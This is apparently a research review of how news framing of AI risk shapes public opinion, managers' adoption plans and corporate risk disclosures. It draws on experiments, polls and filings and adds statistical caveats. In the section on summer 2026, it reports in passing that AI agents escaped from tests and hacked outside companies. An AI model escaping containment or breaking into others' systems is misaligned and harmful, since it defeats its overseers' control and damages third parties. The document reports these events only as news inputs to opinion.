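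The people who read about catastrophes later described a chatbot in more human-like terms, though the strength of this evidence is unclear. Hou and colleagues call it strong but print a Bayes factor of 2.671, and elsewhere they call a value of 2.893 weak. The 2.671 may be a misprint for 2,671. If the effect is real, alarming articles may encourage people to talk about AI as if it were a person, even though human-like wording by itself does not.

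Critics have also proposed new words for particular failures. Freire and colleagues describe a dispute over "hallucination", the usual term for a language model's false statements. The word suggests a mind that has lost touch with reality. One proposed replacement, "AI mirage", suggests that the user is the one experiencing an illusion. Other critics prefer "confabulation" or "bullshit". Each word implies a different fault and so a different fix, but there seems to be no experiment comparing their effects on the public.

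### "AI", "algorithm" or "robot"?

Even the name of the technology can affect how people judge it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) asked 397 people about a system that was given one of ten names, including "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot". The name affected how people perceived the system's properties, such as its complexity.

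In a second experiment, 622 people read about a system that either told a factory employee which machine part to check or judged an employee's performance from recordings of customer calls. The researchers changed only the system's name, or replaced the system with a human manager. The name also affected evaluations such as trust.

The participants knew little about the system except its name. Langer and colleagues suggest that this gives a label more influence, so the effect could well be smaller in a full article that explains what the system does and how often it fails. The participants were also online panel members judging the decision from outside. A manager deciding whether to buy the system would normally also have a demonstration, a price and a contract to consider.

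The name may matter less for views on policy. In an experiment reported by GovAI, 2,000 Americans said whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. The term made no detectable difference, but 82% of Americans agreed that the technology needed careful management, which left little room for a more alarming name to raise support. In another experiment in the same study, people understood "AI", "automation", "machine learning" and "robotics" differently. For nine of ten products, including Google Search and driverless cars, the term affected whether they thought the product used the technology.

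## How do risk messages change what managers think and plan?

In the main experiment on this question, managers who read about AI regulation gave more weight to safety and planned to use less AI. However, they read about laws, not the dangers that news stories describe. Far more large companies list AI as a risk in their annual reports than did in 2023, but firms write those reports partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the reports are weak evidence of what managers believe. The research on managers consists of a few experiments and some surveys, much less than there is on the public.

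### Telling managers about regulation

In August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's launch, four researchers surveyed American managers through an online panel. They published the results online in 2022 and in print in 2024, in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022). The figures below come from their working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), and may differ slightly from the journal's.

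The researchers collected 2,610 responses. They dropped people who weren't managers, worked at businesses with fewer than 50 employees, said they hadn't paid full attention, or finished implausibly fast. That left 1,245 people in health care, retail and wholesale, or transport. About 70% were middle or senior managers, and the rest were owners, partners or top executives.

Everyone first read that early adopters of AI were benefiting from it. The second paragraph differed between five randomly assigned groups:

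- **Control:** managers need to think about AI strategy and about transparency, bias, safety and privacy.
- **General regulation:** a new Algorithmic Accountability Act would make firms disclose how their AI systems work and how they affect safety, bias and privacy.
- **Agency regulation:** the regulator for the manager's own industry was working on AI. In health care, for example, it planned to approve AI products before firms could sell them.
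- **Existing law:** a firm could already be liable for using AI negligently or for discriminating when it hires or fires people.
- **Data privacy:** a new California law would govern how firms use personal data, and other states would probably follow.

The control group also read about bias, safety and privacy, so any differences probably reflect the prospect of legal rules and not just a reminder that AI has risks. For the same reason, the experiment can't show the effect of a warning about AI's dangers alone.

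The agency texts also had little in common. The transport text said that the regulator wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles, which is closer to reassurance than a warning. The general text told managers to expect the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2020, although Congress was still debating a version of it in 2022.

### Less AI, more strategy

Managers estimated how many business processes they would use AI for over the following year, from 0 to 10 or more. They also divided an AI budget among six kinds of spending and rated the importance of five ethical issues. The table shows how each text changed the answers compared with the control text. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

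| Text | Processes using AI | Budget for strategy (points) | Budget for training (points) | Budget for buying software (points) | Importance of safety (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General regulation | −0.55* | +3.0* | −2.3 | −1.7 | +0.24* |
| Agency regulation | −0.39 | +2.2 | −1.5 | −1.9 | +0.30* |
| Existing law | −0.62* | +2.7 | −2.0 | −2.0 | +0.25* |
| Data privacy | −0.44* | +0.4 | −1.7 | −1.1 | +0.19* |

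The budget figures are percentage points of the AI budget. The researchers' statistical model assumes that an underlying attitude produces the 1-to-5 ratings, and the last column is in standard deviations of that attitude.

The average manager planned to adopt AI in 3.4 processes, so a fall of 0.55 is about 16%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. This effect is small by the usual rule of thumb, but larger than the effect of risk articles on the public's support for regulation.

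Safety was the only issue that all four texts made more important to managers. The texts on existing law and data privacy made privacy more important to them, and the agency texts did the same for transparency. The evidence on bias is weaker, since only the agency texts had an effect, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10. None of the texts detectably changed how important managers considered layoffs.

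The budget shares had to add up to 100%, so managers who gave more to strategy had to give less to something else. They seem to have cut mainly staff training and software, but none of those cuts is significant at the 5% level. All eight estimates are negative, but they depend on the same control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Managers who read about existing law or data privacy also planned to hire more managers. Lee and colleagues conclude that information about regulation makes firms "think". Managers who had just read about disclosure rules might also have counted spending on lawyers and compliance staff as strategy.

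The experiment gives little reason to think that general and industry-specific regulation have different effects. The researchers conclude that industry-specific rules deter firms less, because the general text significantly reduced planned adoption and the agency texts did not. But the two estimates differ by only 0.17 processes, less than the standard error of either.

The four texts and 22 outcomes make 88 tests, which is another reason for caution. Chance alone would produce four or five p-values below 0.05. There were thirteen, so the texts probably had some effects, but no single result would remain significant after the simplest correction for that many tests.

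Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the researchers, describes a trade-off between ethical awareness and adoption. On average, managers given information about regulation rated safety as more important and planned to adopt less AI. That doesn't show that the same managers did both, or that worry about safety made them cut back. A manager might plan to adopt less AI because compliance looks expensive.

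### Which managers changed their plans?

Retail and wholesale managers cut their plans the most. Each of the four texts lowered their planned adoption by a fifth to a quarter, though the effect of the general text was significant only at the 10% level. In health care, the estimates were smaller and less certain. None of the texts detectably reduced planned adoption among transport managers, but there were only about 46 of them in each group.

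After reading the general text, transport managers raised strategy's share of their budgets by 7.7 percentage points and cut training's share by 6.9 points. The general and agency texts increased plans to file AI patents in health care, while the general text reduced such plans in retail. Retail managers who read the general text also considered privacy less important, perhaps because they expected clear rules to protect it. With this many subgroups, chance is an equally good explanation.

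Managers at firms with revenue below $10 million seemed more sensitive. They reduced planned adoption by about 16% to 21%, depending on the text, compared with 2% to 11% at larger firms. The pattern is plausible because larger firms can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more sales, but for each text the gap could be due to chance. After reading the general text, managers at small firms raised the share of their AI budget for strategy by 5.8 percentage points and cut the share for training by 4.6. Managers at large firms raised the share for hiring people to run AI systems by 5.4 points.

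The revenue figures look unreliable. About 22% of managers reported annual revenue below $1 million, even though everyone supposedly worked at a business with at least 50 employees. That would be less than $20,000 per employee. Some may have guessed, or given figures for a single branch. About three-quarters also said that their business already used machine learning, but only 47% of companies used any AI, according to the survey's introduction. Many of these managers may not decide what AI their firm buys.

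Brookings acknowledges that the experiment measured intentions, not behaviour. A manager who says in a seven-minute survey that the firm will use AI in three processes instead of four may not act on that answer. The experiment was also run when few managers had used a chatbot for work and there were far fewer AI laws, so a newspaper story about a dangerous model might affect today's managers quite differently.

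### AI as a risk to the firm

Corporate-risk framing presents AI as a legal, financial, security or reputational risk to a company. For example, if a chatbot gives a customer dangerous medical advice, a newspaper may present this as a danger to patients, while the company's annual report presents it as a possible lawsuit and a threat to the brand.

The clearest examples are in Form 10-K, the annual report that US public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. Its "Risk Factors" section covers the most significant risks to the company or its shares. The Conference Board, a business research and membership organisation, found that 12% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed AI as a material risk in 2023. Fortune (2025) reports the organisation's figure for 2024 as 58%. The figure was 72% by August 2025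 and 83% by December, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*. These figures count robotics and other automation as AI, so not all of the warnings are about chatbots and similar systems. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found a similar rise after 2023 among large European companies.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 US public companies. The share that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Smaller companies mention AI less.

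The table shows some of the specific concerns The Conference Board counted in the August 2025 data. A company can appear in more than one row.

| Concern | Companies |
|---|---|
| AI projects that fail or disappoint, harming the firm's reputation | 45 |
| Mistakes by AI that customers use | 42 |
| Changing regulation | 41 |
| Cyberattacks that AI makes stronger | 40 |
| Disputes over intellectual property | 24 |
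| Costs and uncertain returns of adopting AI | 8 |

Reputation was the most common concern, cited by 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the AI passages from 50 companies and found that legal and competitive risks came up most often and reputational risks least often. The two studies covered different firms, and the risk categories overlap. For example, a lawsuit over a biased hiring tool is a legal problem that also damages a firm's reputation. A ranking of companies' top AI risks therefore depends a good deal on how researchers classify them.

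The competitive risks companies described are the best evidence here of a fear of falling behind. Companies warned that they might adopt AI too slowly, lose customers to new rivals or have to invest huge sums to keep up. The Danish trade press similarly gave negative coverage to firms that used too little AI. Someone who reads only that a company "faces AI risk" can't tell whether it fears using too much AI or too little.

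None of the 50 companies mentioned job losses across society, environmental damage or dangerous AI capabilities, although the sample included Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and seven other technology giants. When the technology companies did mention harm to society, they often attributed it to misuse by other people.

### Risks and opportunities in the same report

In a University of Oregon master's thesis, *Constructing Legitimacy Through AI Disclosure*, Sage (2025) looked at what else companies say about AI, assigning one main theme to each of 782 paragraphs from 100 companies' reports for the 2024 fiscal year. Opportunities were the most common theme (30%), followed by risk (26%) and regulation (18%). Only 4% of paragraphs were mainly about ethics. Sage chose all 100 companies because they mentioned AI, so the thesis can't show how many companies do.

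Sage expected companies under more public and regulatory scrutiny to say more about risk and regulation, and reports that they did. But these companies also wrote far more about AI in general, an average of 2,071 words compared with 493 for the others. Sage's percentages show what share of all the risk paragraphs came from heavily scrutinised firms. To see what a firm emphasises, we need the share of its own paragraphs that are about risk:

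$$\frac{130}{574} \approx 23\% \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{76}{208} \approx 37\%$$

Companies under high scrutiny gave risk a smaller share of their AI paragraphs than other companies did, but they gave more space to regulation, at 21% compared with 11%. They may have been trying to show investors that AI was good for the business and that they were following the rules.

### Why filings are a poor guide to what managers believe

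A company that leaves an important risk out of its disclosures can face a lawsuit or SEC action, while adding a sentence costs almost nothing. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance that leaving out a warning about AI will lead to a $10 million loss. The expected cost of leaving it out is $100,000, so the lawyer adds the warning even if nobody in management is worried. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of these risk disclosures "inherently defensive".

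The same fear of lawsuits can stop companies from being specific. The warning "Our AI systems may produce inaccurate results" protects the firm, but adding that "our claims software wrongly rejected 4% of cases last year" might help someone sue it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a lot of vague standard wording. They also note that companies have to report only risks to themselves and their investors, so managers may be deeply worried about a danger to society that never appears in the report.

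This makes the jump from 12% to 83% hard to interpret. Managers may have become more worried, but companies were also using more AI, legislators were writing new rules, and the SEC was warning firms not to exaggerate what their AI could do. Lawyers may also have copied each other. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026) notes that the SEC has no specific rules on AI disclosure, so firms must judge how much to say. Alarming news stories could have contributed, but these counts can't separate their effect from the other changes that followed ChatGPT's launch.

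Research on earlier risks suggests that regulators greatly influence how much companies report. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, companies often under-reported climate risks until regulators intervened, and they wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued new guidance. Researchers still disagree about whether the longer cybersecurity reports were any better.

Many companies also rewrite their AI risk disclosures. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites an Autonomy Institute finding that 380 of 503 S&P 500 filings added or expanded AI risk language in 2025. This at least shows that someone at most large companies looked at the subject again. Most annual reports covering the AI incidents of summer 2026 won't appear until early 2027, so it's too soon to see how those incidents changed the wording.

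### What boards do about it

Few companies report that their boards of directors oversee AI, although one might expect boards to do so if the warnings reflected serious concern. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, reviewed more than 3,000 US companies and found that only 245, about 8%, disclosed any board-level oversight of AI, according to *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026). Some boards may discuss AI without reporting it.

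Few of the largest firms also report having AI experts on their boards. The Conference Board found that 51% of S&P 500 companies disclosed technology skills among their directors, but under 3% disclosed AI expertise. Morrison's *AI Governance* (2026) reports that a Conference Board survey of 130 executives suggests many companies have written AI principles but apply them unevenly. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* describes a different survey, which measured how often boards discuss AI. Frequent discussion doesn't show that a board considers the dangers of AI, because it may only be discussing how to use AI faster.

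These surveys describe what companies had in place at a single point in time. They can't show whether a frightening article, a lawsuit or an accident prompted any of it.

### Does wording change how managers check AI's work?

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured what managers did as well as what they said. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Of these, 31% said their company's leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents appeared on the company's organisation charts.

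About a week later, 813 of these managers reviewed up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned managers to be told that the documents came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The experiment tested the effect of a label rather than a warning about AI risk, but it is among the few that show whether framing affects managers' work.

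The March 2026 draft, which its authors marked as preliminary, found no significant average effect on any main outcome. Differences appeared only among managers whose companies already put AI agents on their charts. The researchers scored accuracy with a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ is the share of flagged passages that were errors, and $R$ is the share of all errors that the manager found. In this subgroup, managers who thought the documents came from an AI employee scored about 0.07, or 16%, lower than those who thought they came from an AI tool, who averaged 0.44. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

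If 23% of the 813 were in the subgroup, each version had only about 60 such managers. Companies that put software on their organisation charts also differ from others in many ways, so the charts may not be why the label mattered. The researchers checked firm size, industry and use of AI, and none produced the same pattern.

Readers of the business press could easily think the effect much more general than the March draft found. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the team and a colleague, says that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. It refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers but does not mention that the draft found the effect only in a subgroup. The 18% may come from a later analysis, since HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* mentions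 a July version of the paper.

The experiment also shows how much stated caution can differ from caution that costs money. In the comparison group, 98% of managers asked for another review of the documents when it was free, but only 45% did when an unnecessary request could cost them money. A survey that asks managers whether they would support more checks on AI is closer to the situation where the request was free.

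In the survey, managers whose leaders described AI as an employee were more enthusiastic about adopting it but also more worried about their jobs. When the researchers randomly assigned the wording, it affected neither their enthusiasm nor their worry. The correlation in the survey may instead reflect other differences between companies, such as how quickly they are automating work.

### Investors are not managers

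Companies write their risk sections for investors, whose reactions are easier to measure because they appear in share prices. A fall in prices after a widely read scenario about AI may look like proof that the scenario frightened people. To check, economists compare a share's return with what they would expect from the market's movement that day:

$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here $R$ is the share's return, $R_m$ is the market's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the share usually moves relative to the market. Suppose a software company has an $\alpha$ of zero and a $\beta$ of 1.2. If the market falls by 2%, the company's shares are expected to fall by 2.4%. If they fall by 7%, the unexplained return is −4.6%, which could still come from other news on the same day.

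Even a real effect on share prices would be weak evidence of fear of dangerous AI. Investors may sell a software company's shares because they expect AI to work so well that customers no longer need the company's products. Some may sell only because they expect others to. The company's managers could respond by buying more AI to avoid falling behind other firms. Share prices are also a poor measure of whether investors expect extinction, since an investor who does has no obvious way to profit from being right.

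### A test with trade articles

There seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigns articles about AI's dangers to managers, though work on managers is scattered across law, accounting and management journals, so one may exist. Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could recruit people who approve software purchases and give each of them one of four articles in the style of a trade magazine:

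- An AI billing system makes serious errors, and the hospital that uses it faces lawsuits and loses business.
- The same system makes the same errors, and patients go without treatment because of false debts.
- A rival hospital saves a lot of money with a similar system.
- A hospital renegotiates the lease on its offices.

Comparing responses to the first two articles would show whether managers respond more to danger to the firm or to danger to other people. The third would test how managers respond to the fear of falling behind. After reading, the managers would rate their concern and say what they planned to buy, as in the 2019 experiment.

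To measure what managers do, the researchers could ask them to review a contract for an AI system and count how many notice that it doesn't require safety testing. They could also offer managers a choice between a free hour with a safety auditor and one with a sales consultant. Three months later, they could ask for records of what each firm had bought, tested or cancelled.

The main difficulty is finding enough managers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations, each group needs about

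$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For an effect of 0.2, similar to the fall in planned adoption in 2019, that is 392 managers per article, or almost 1,600 in total. If the articles affected managers' plans only as much as the mock risk article affected the public's support for regulation, about 0.12, each group would need nearly 1,100.

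## Has coverage moved public opinion over time?

Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2022, and most of the increase came in the months after ChatGPT's launch, when news coverage surged. The coverage may have changed opinion, but people were also trying chatbots for the first time and hearing predictions about their jobs, and no published study seems to separate these causes. The polls cover the general public, mostly in the US, and there is no comparable series for managers.

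### What Americans thought in late 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from March to October 2026. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap depended on the question. In June, Pew Research Center asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel, and 52% said more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited. In March, Quinnipiac University had asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, without offering a middle answer, and 55% said harm and 34% good. Part of the difference between 9% and 34% probably comes from people with mixed feelings who had to pick a side, though the two questions also ask about different things.

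Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random, because online panels that anyone can join can give badly wrong results. The age of the data matters too. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey in which most of the 402 participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Despite the headline, the survey can't describe opinion in 2026, because the researchers questioned these people in June 2023, almost three years before the article appeared, and half of them had just spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot.

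Polls from September 2026 found widespread support for slowing AI down. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slow in a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and want development slowed but not stopped. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Even after a summer of news about runaway AI agents, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves.

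Polls about extinction show how easily a change in wording can create a false trend. In June 2025, 43% of Americans told the polling firm YouGov (2025) that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The 30-point difference is not reliable evidence of a rise in concern, because it is much easier to agree that something could potentially threaten survival than to worry about it ending the human race, and the two pollsters recruit people differently. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned.

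AI's salience as a political issue is much lower than public concern about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In the poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because the poll asked only for people's top two issues. Still, salience could clearly rise a lot without any change in how dangerous people think AI is.

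### How opinion has changed since 2022

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. Pew's survey question is one of the best available sources. The table shows the percentage of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
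|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Overall concern rose by 14 points in 2023 and has hardly changed since, but the trend differs by age. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Each age group is only part of the sample, so a change of a few points in one year could be chance, but these changes are large. The decline in the older group is hard to reconcile with the idea that news coverage made the whole country more worried after 2023.

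Other polls show a second rise. In YouGov's polling, the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

These results may differ from Pew's because Pew offers a middle answer that undecided people can keep choosing. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4 points, from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell by 7, from 18% to 11%. Much of the rise in the share expecting more harm than good could therefore come from undecided people making up their minds.

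### Coverage and its rivals

The rise in 2023 is the strongest evidence that coverage affects opinion, since media attention to AI grew tenfold after ChatGPT's launch and focused more on danger. But the launch itself could explain both the coverage and the change in opinion. It gave millions of people access to a capable chatbot, gave reporters something to write about and started arguments about schools and jobs.

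If coverage made people more concerned about AI, concern might have risen more among those who had encountered more coverage. *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, from America's New Majority Project, includes figures, apparently from Pew, that allow a crude check. Between December 2022 and 2023, the share more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 47% among people very familiar with AI, and from 39% to 58% among those slightly familiar with it. The increases are about the same, but this is only weak evidence that coverage wasn't responsible, because people can become familiar with AI by using it as well as by reading about it, and many must have moved between the groups during the year.

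Personal use of AI explains differences between people much better than it explains change. In March 2025, YouGov found that 17% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected a negative effect on society, compared with 50% of everyone else. Three months later the figure for weekly users was 27%. They made up 32% of the sample, and 47% of the whole sample was negative, so the share $x$ among everyone else must satisfy:

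$$0.32 \times 27 + 0.68 \times x = 47$$

This gives about 56%. Both groups had become more negative, one by 10 points and the other by 6. Quinnipiac found a similar pattern. Pessimism grew while the share of Americans who used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%. If using AI simply made people comfortable with it, pessimism should have fallen.

Using AI could also make some people more worried. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, people who rated AI's risks to society as high most often said this was because AI would erode human abilities. A student might notice that effect in their own work without reading about it in the news. McClain and Park report that adults under 30 are as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as to say they help it.

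Worry about jobs is a plausible explanation for the change in general concern about AI among adults under 30, but a weak one for those aged 50 to 64. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61% to 73% in Pew's surveys, and Gallup (2026) found a similar rise, from 62% to 75%, in a single year. The 50-to-64 group also became slightly more likely to expect job losses, by 3 points in Pew's surveys, but their general concern about AI fell by 9 points.

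People are much more pessimistic about the country's jobs than about their own. In March 2026, 70% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, but only 30% of employed respondents worried that AI would make their own jobs obsolete. In YouGov's polls, 35% of workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI in both July 2023 and June 2025, although people's views of AI's effect on society got much worse in the last six months of that period. In an earlier YouGov poll, just 13% of Americans knew anyone who had lost work or hours to AI.

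That last figure makes it hard to treat job worries as an explanation separate from media coverage. If most people have never met anyone who lost work to AI, the news is an obvious possible source of their worry, as are employers, friends and their own experience of what a chatbot can do. The usual poll question doesn't separate the effects of layoffs, the reporting of layoffs and the way reporters frame them.

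Local opposition to data centres probably came too late to explain much of the trend. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) describes a Chapman University survey in which AI harming the political process ranked third among Americans' fears and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Fears about AI had never reached the top ten before. The survey came out in October, during an election campaign in which data centres were a major issue, but the researchers had collected the answers in the spring, before opposition had hardened in many towns. Data centres may have increased concern since then. Researchers could test this by comparing towns where a company has proposed a data centre with similar towns where nobody has, because people in both see the same national news.

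The influence of politics is clearer in recent polls. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, citing competition with China, and that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Some Democrats may have turned against AI because they associate it with Trump, or some Republicans may have become more relaxed about it for the same reason. But Democrats and Republicans also choose different news, so even a widening gap between them would not show whether politicians or journalists had caused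 it.

### Did the summer of 2026 change minds?

AI agents escaped from tests and hacked outside companies in the summer of 2026, and in September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction. If alarming news moves opinion quickly, opinion should have shifted during those months.

Answers to general poll questions have changed little. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll and 53% in its poll at the end of September. A majority already thought AI was moving too fast before any of this happened, with 71% saying so in a May poll by YouGov (2026). AP-NORC's figure in September was lower, at 64%, but the two pollsters use different panels, so the difference is not evidence of a fall.

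Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a monthly comparison. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of adults said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was the same, the margin for the difference between the two polls is:

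$$\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2 \text{ points}$$

The true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7, so the poll can't establish that anxiety increased, although "new high" accurately describes the number. The August poll probably also came after many people had heard about the first escape, which would make it a poor baseline for the summer.

These results don't rule out an effect from the incidents. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, and a person can be shocked that an AI agent broke into a company's computers without expecting harm in their own life. The question about human survival would be a better test, but there is no published figure from before the summer to compare it with. The incidents might also have affected how much attention people pay to AI risk, or their support for particular laws, more than their general pessimism.

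If the incidents did change minds, they must have done so mostly through reports. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* describes polls by the research organisation Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September that found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Direct experience is therefore unlikely to explain any rise in concern over the summer. The polls don't show whether people reacted to the facts or to how journalists framed them.

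### What would settle it

A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, would help most in finding out whether coverage has moved opinion. Pew already draws its samples from a standing panel. If researchers knew what each person had read between two interviews, they could check whether people who saw more alarming coverage later became more worried, and whether people who were already worried sought out more of it.

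Researchers can also use a survey that happens to be under way when news breaks. If a pollster interviews 300 people a day for ten days, and news of an AI escape breaks on the evening of the fifth, the 1,500 people interviewed before the news can be compared with the 1,500 interviewed after it. A survey of that size would reliably detect a change of about 5 percentage points. The researchers would have to check that people who answer late resemble those who answer early, and the result still wouldn't separate the effect of the event from the effect of its coverage.

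To isolate the framing, researchers need audiences that heard about the same event in different ways. Imagine that concern rises from 50% to 58% among readers of a paper that calls the escape a warning of catastrophe, and from 40% to 44% among readers of one that calls it a software fault. The estimated effect of the difference in coverage is:

$$(58 - 50) - (44 - 40) = 4 \text{ points}$$

Comparing how opinion changed among two newspapers' readers isolates the effect of coverage only if both groups' opinions would have changed by the same amount had the papers covered the story identically. That is doubtful if one paper's readers are mostly Democrats and the other's are mostly Republicans.

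For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Over the week, the articles increased Twitter discussion of those subjects by about 63% of a normal day's volume. This is good evidence that news gets people talking, which is closer to agenda setting than to framing. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on AI, or a panel or event study of the summer incidents.

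### Why effects in experiments may not add up

A single article about AI's risks lowered readers' expectations by 0.8 points on a 7-point scale, yet concern in Pew's surveys hasn't risen since 2023 despite thousands of such articles. One reason may be that the effects fade. In a field experiment during a Texas governor's race, Alan Gerber and colleagues (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011) randomly assigned about $2 million of advertising across media markets and interviewed around 1,000 voters a day. The television adverts strongly affected voting preferences, but only for a short time.

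The effects of printed arguments can last longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), found that opinion articles moved readers' policy views by about half a point on a 7-point scale and that effects remained a month later. One of their two samples was made up of elites such as policy professionals, who changed their minds only slightly less than the public did. This is weak evidence that managers can be persuaded too, though none of the articles warned about AI.

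Fading does not mean that steady coverage has no effect. Suppose a weekly article raises someone's concern by $E$ points and a fraction $r$ of the effect survives until the next week. After many weeks, the total approaches:

$$E + rE + r^2E + \dots = \frac{E}{1 - r}$$

If each article has an effect of 0.2 points and half of that effect remains a week later, the total effect levels off at 0.4 points, however many articles the person reads. Concern would rise when coverage increased, stay level while it continued and fall if it stopped. Pew's average since 2022 looks a bit like this pattern, but the different trends by age do not. Real readers would also learn less from the tenth article than from the first.

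Amsalem and Zoizner found that competing frames weaken the effect further. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when competing messages arrive days or weeks apart, most people give more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one has faded. People who think carefully about a message when they first get it are more likely to stick with it. A reader who sees a story about an AI escape on Monday and one about a new cancer drug on Friday may end the week with roughly the same view of AI they had at the start.

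People also choose their news. In an experiment, researchers can give an article about AI's dangers to someone who would normally skip it, and that person may be easy to persuade because the arguments are new to them. Outside the experiment, the article mostly reaches people who are already interested in AI and have heard the arguments before.

The main experiments on AI news, including those by Hoes and Gilardi and by Brodeur and colleagues, measured attitudes right after people read the texts. Few if any studies have followed up days or weeks later, so nobody can yet say how long the effects last. Finding out would cost little, since online panels let researchers invite the same people back.

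### Why comparing countries doesn't help much

North American news is more cautious about AI than news elsewhere, and Americans are more worried about AI than most people, but the coverage may not have caused the worry. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup and Microsoft survey in 37 countries. The US was one of only three where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones. Canada also ranked near the top for worry, but so did five countries outside North America (Britain, the Netherlands, Ireland, New Zealand and Malta).

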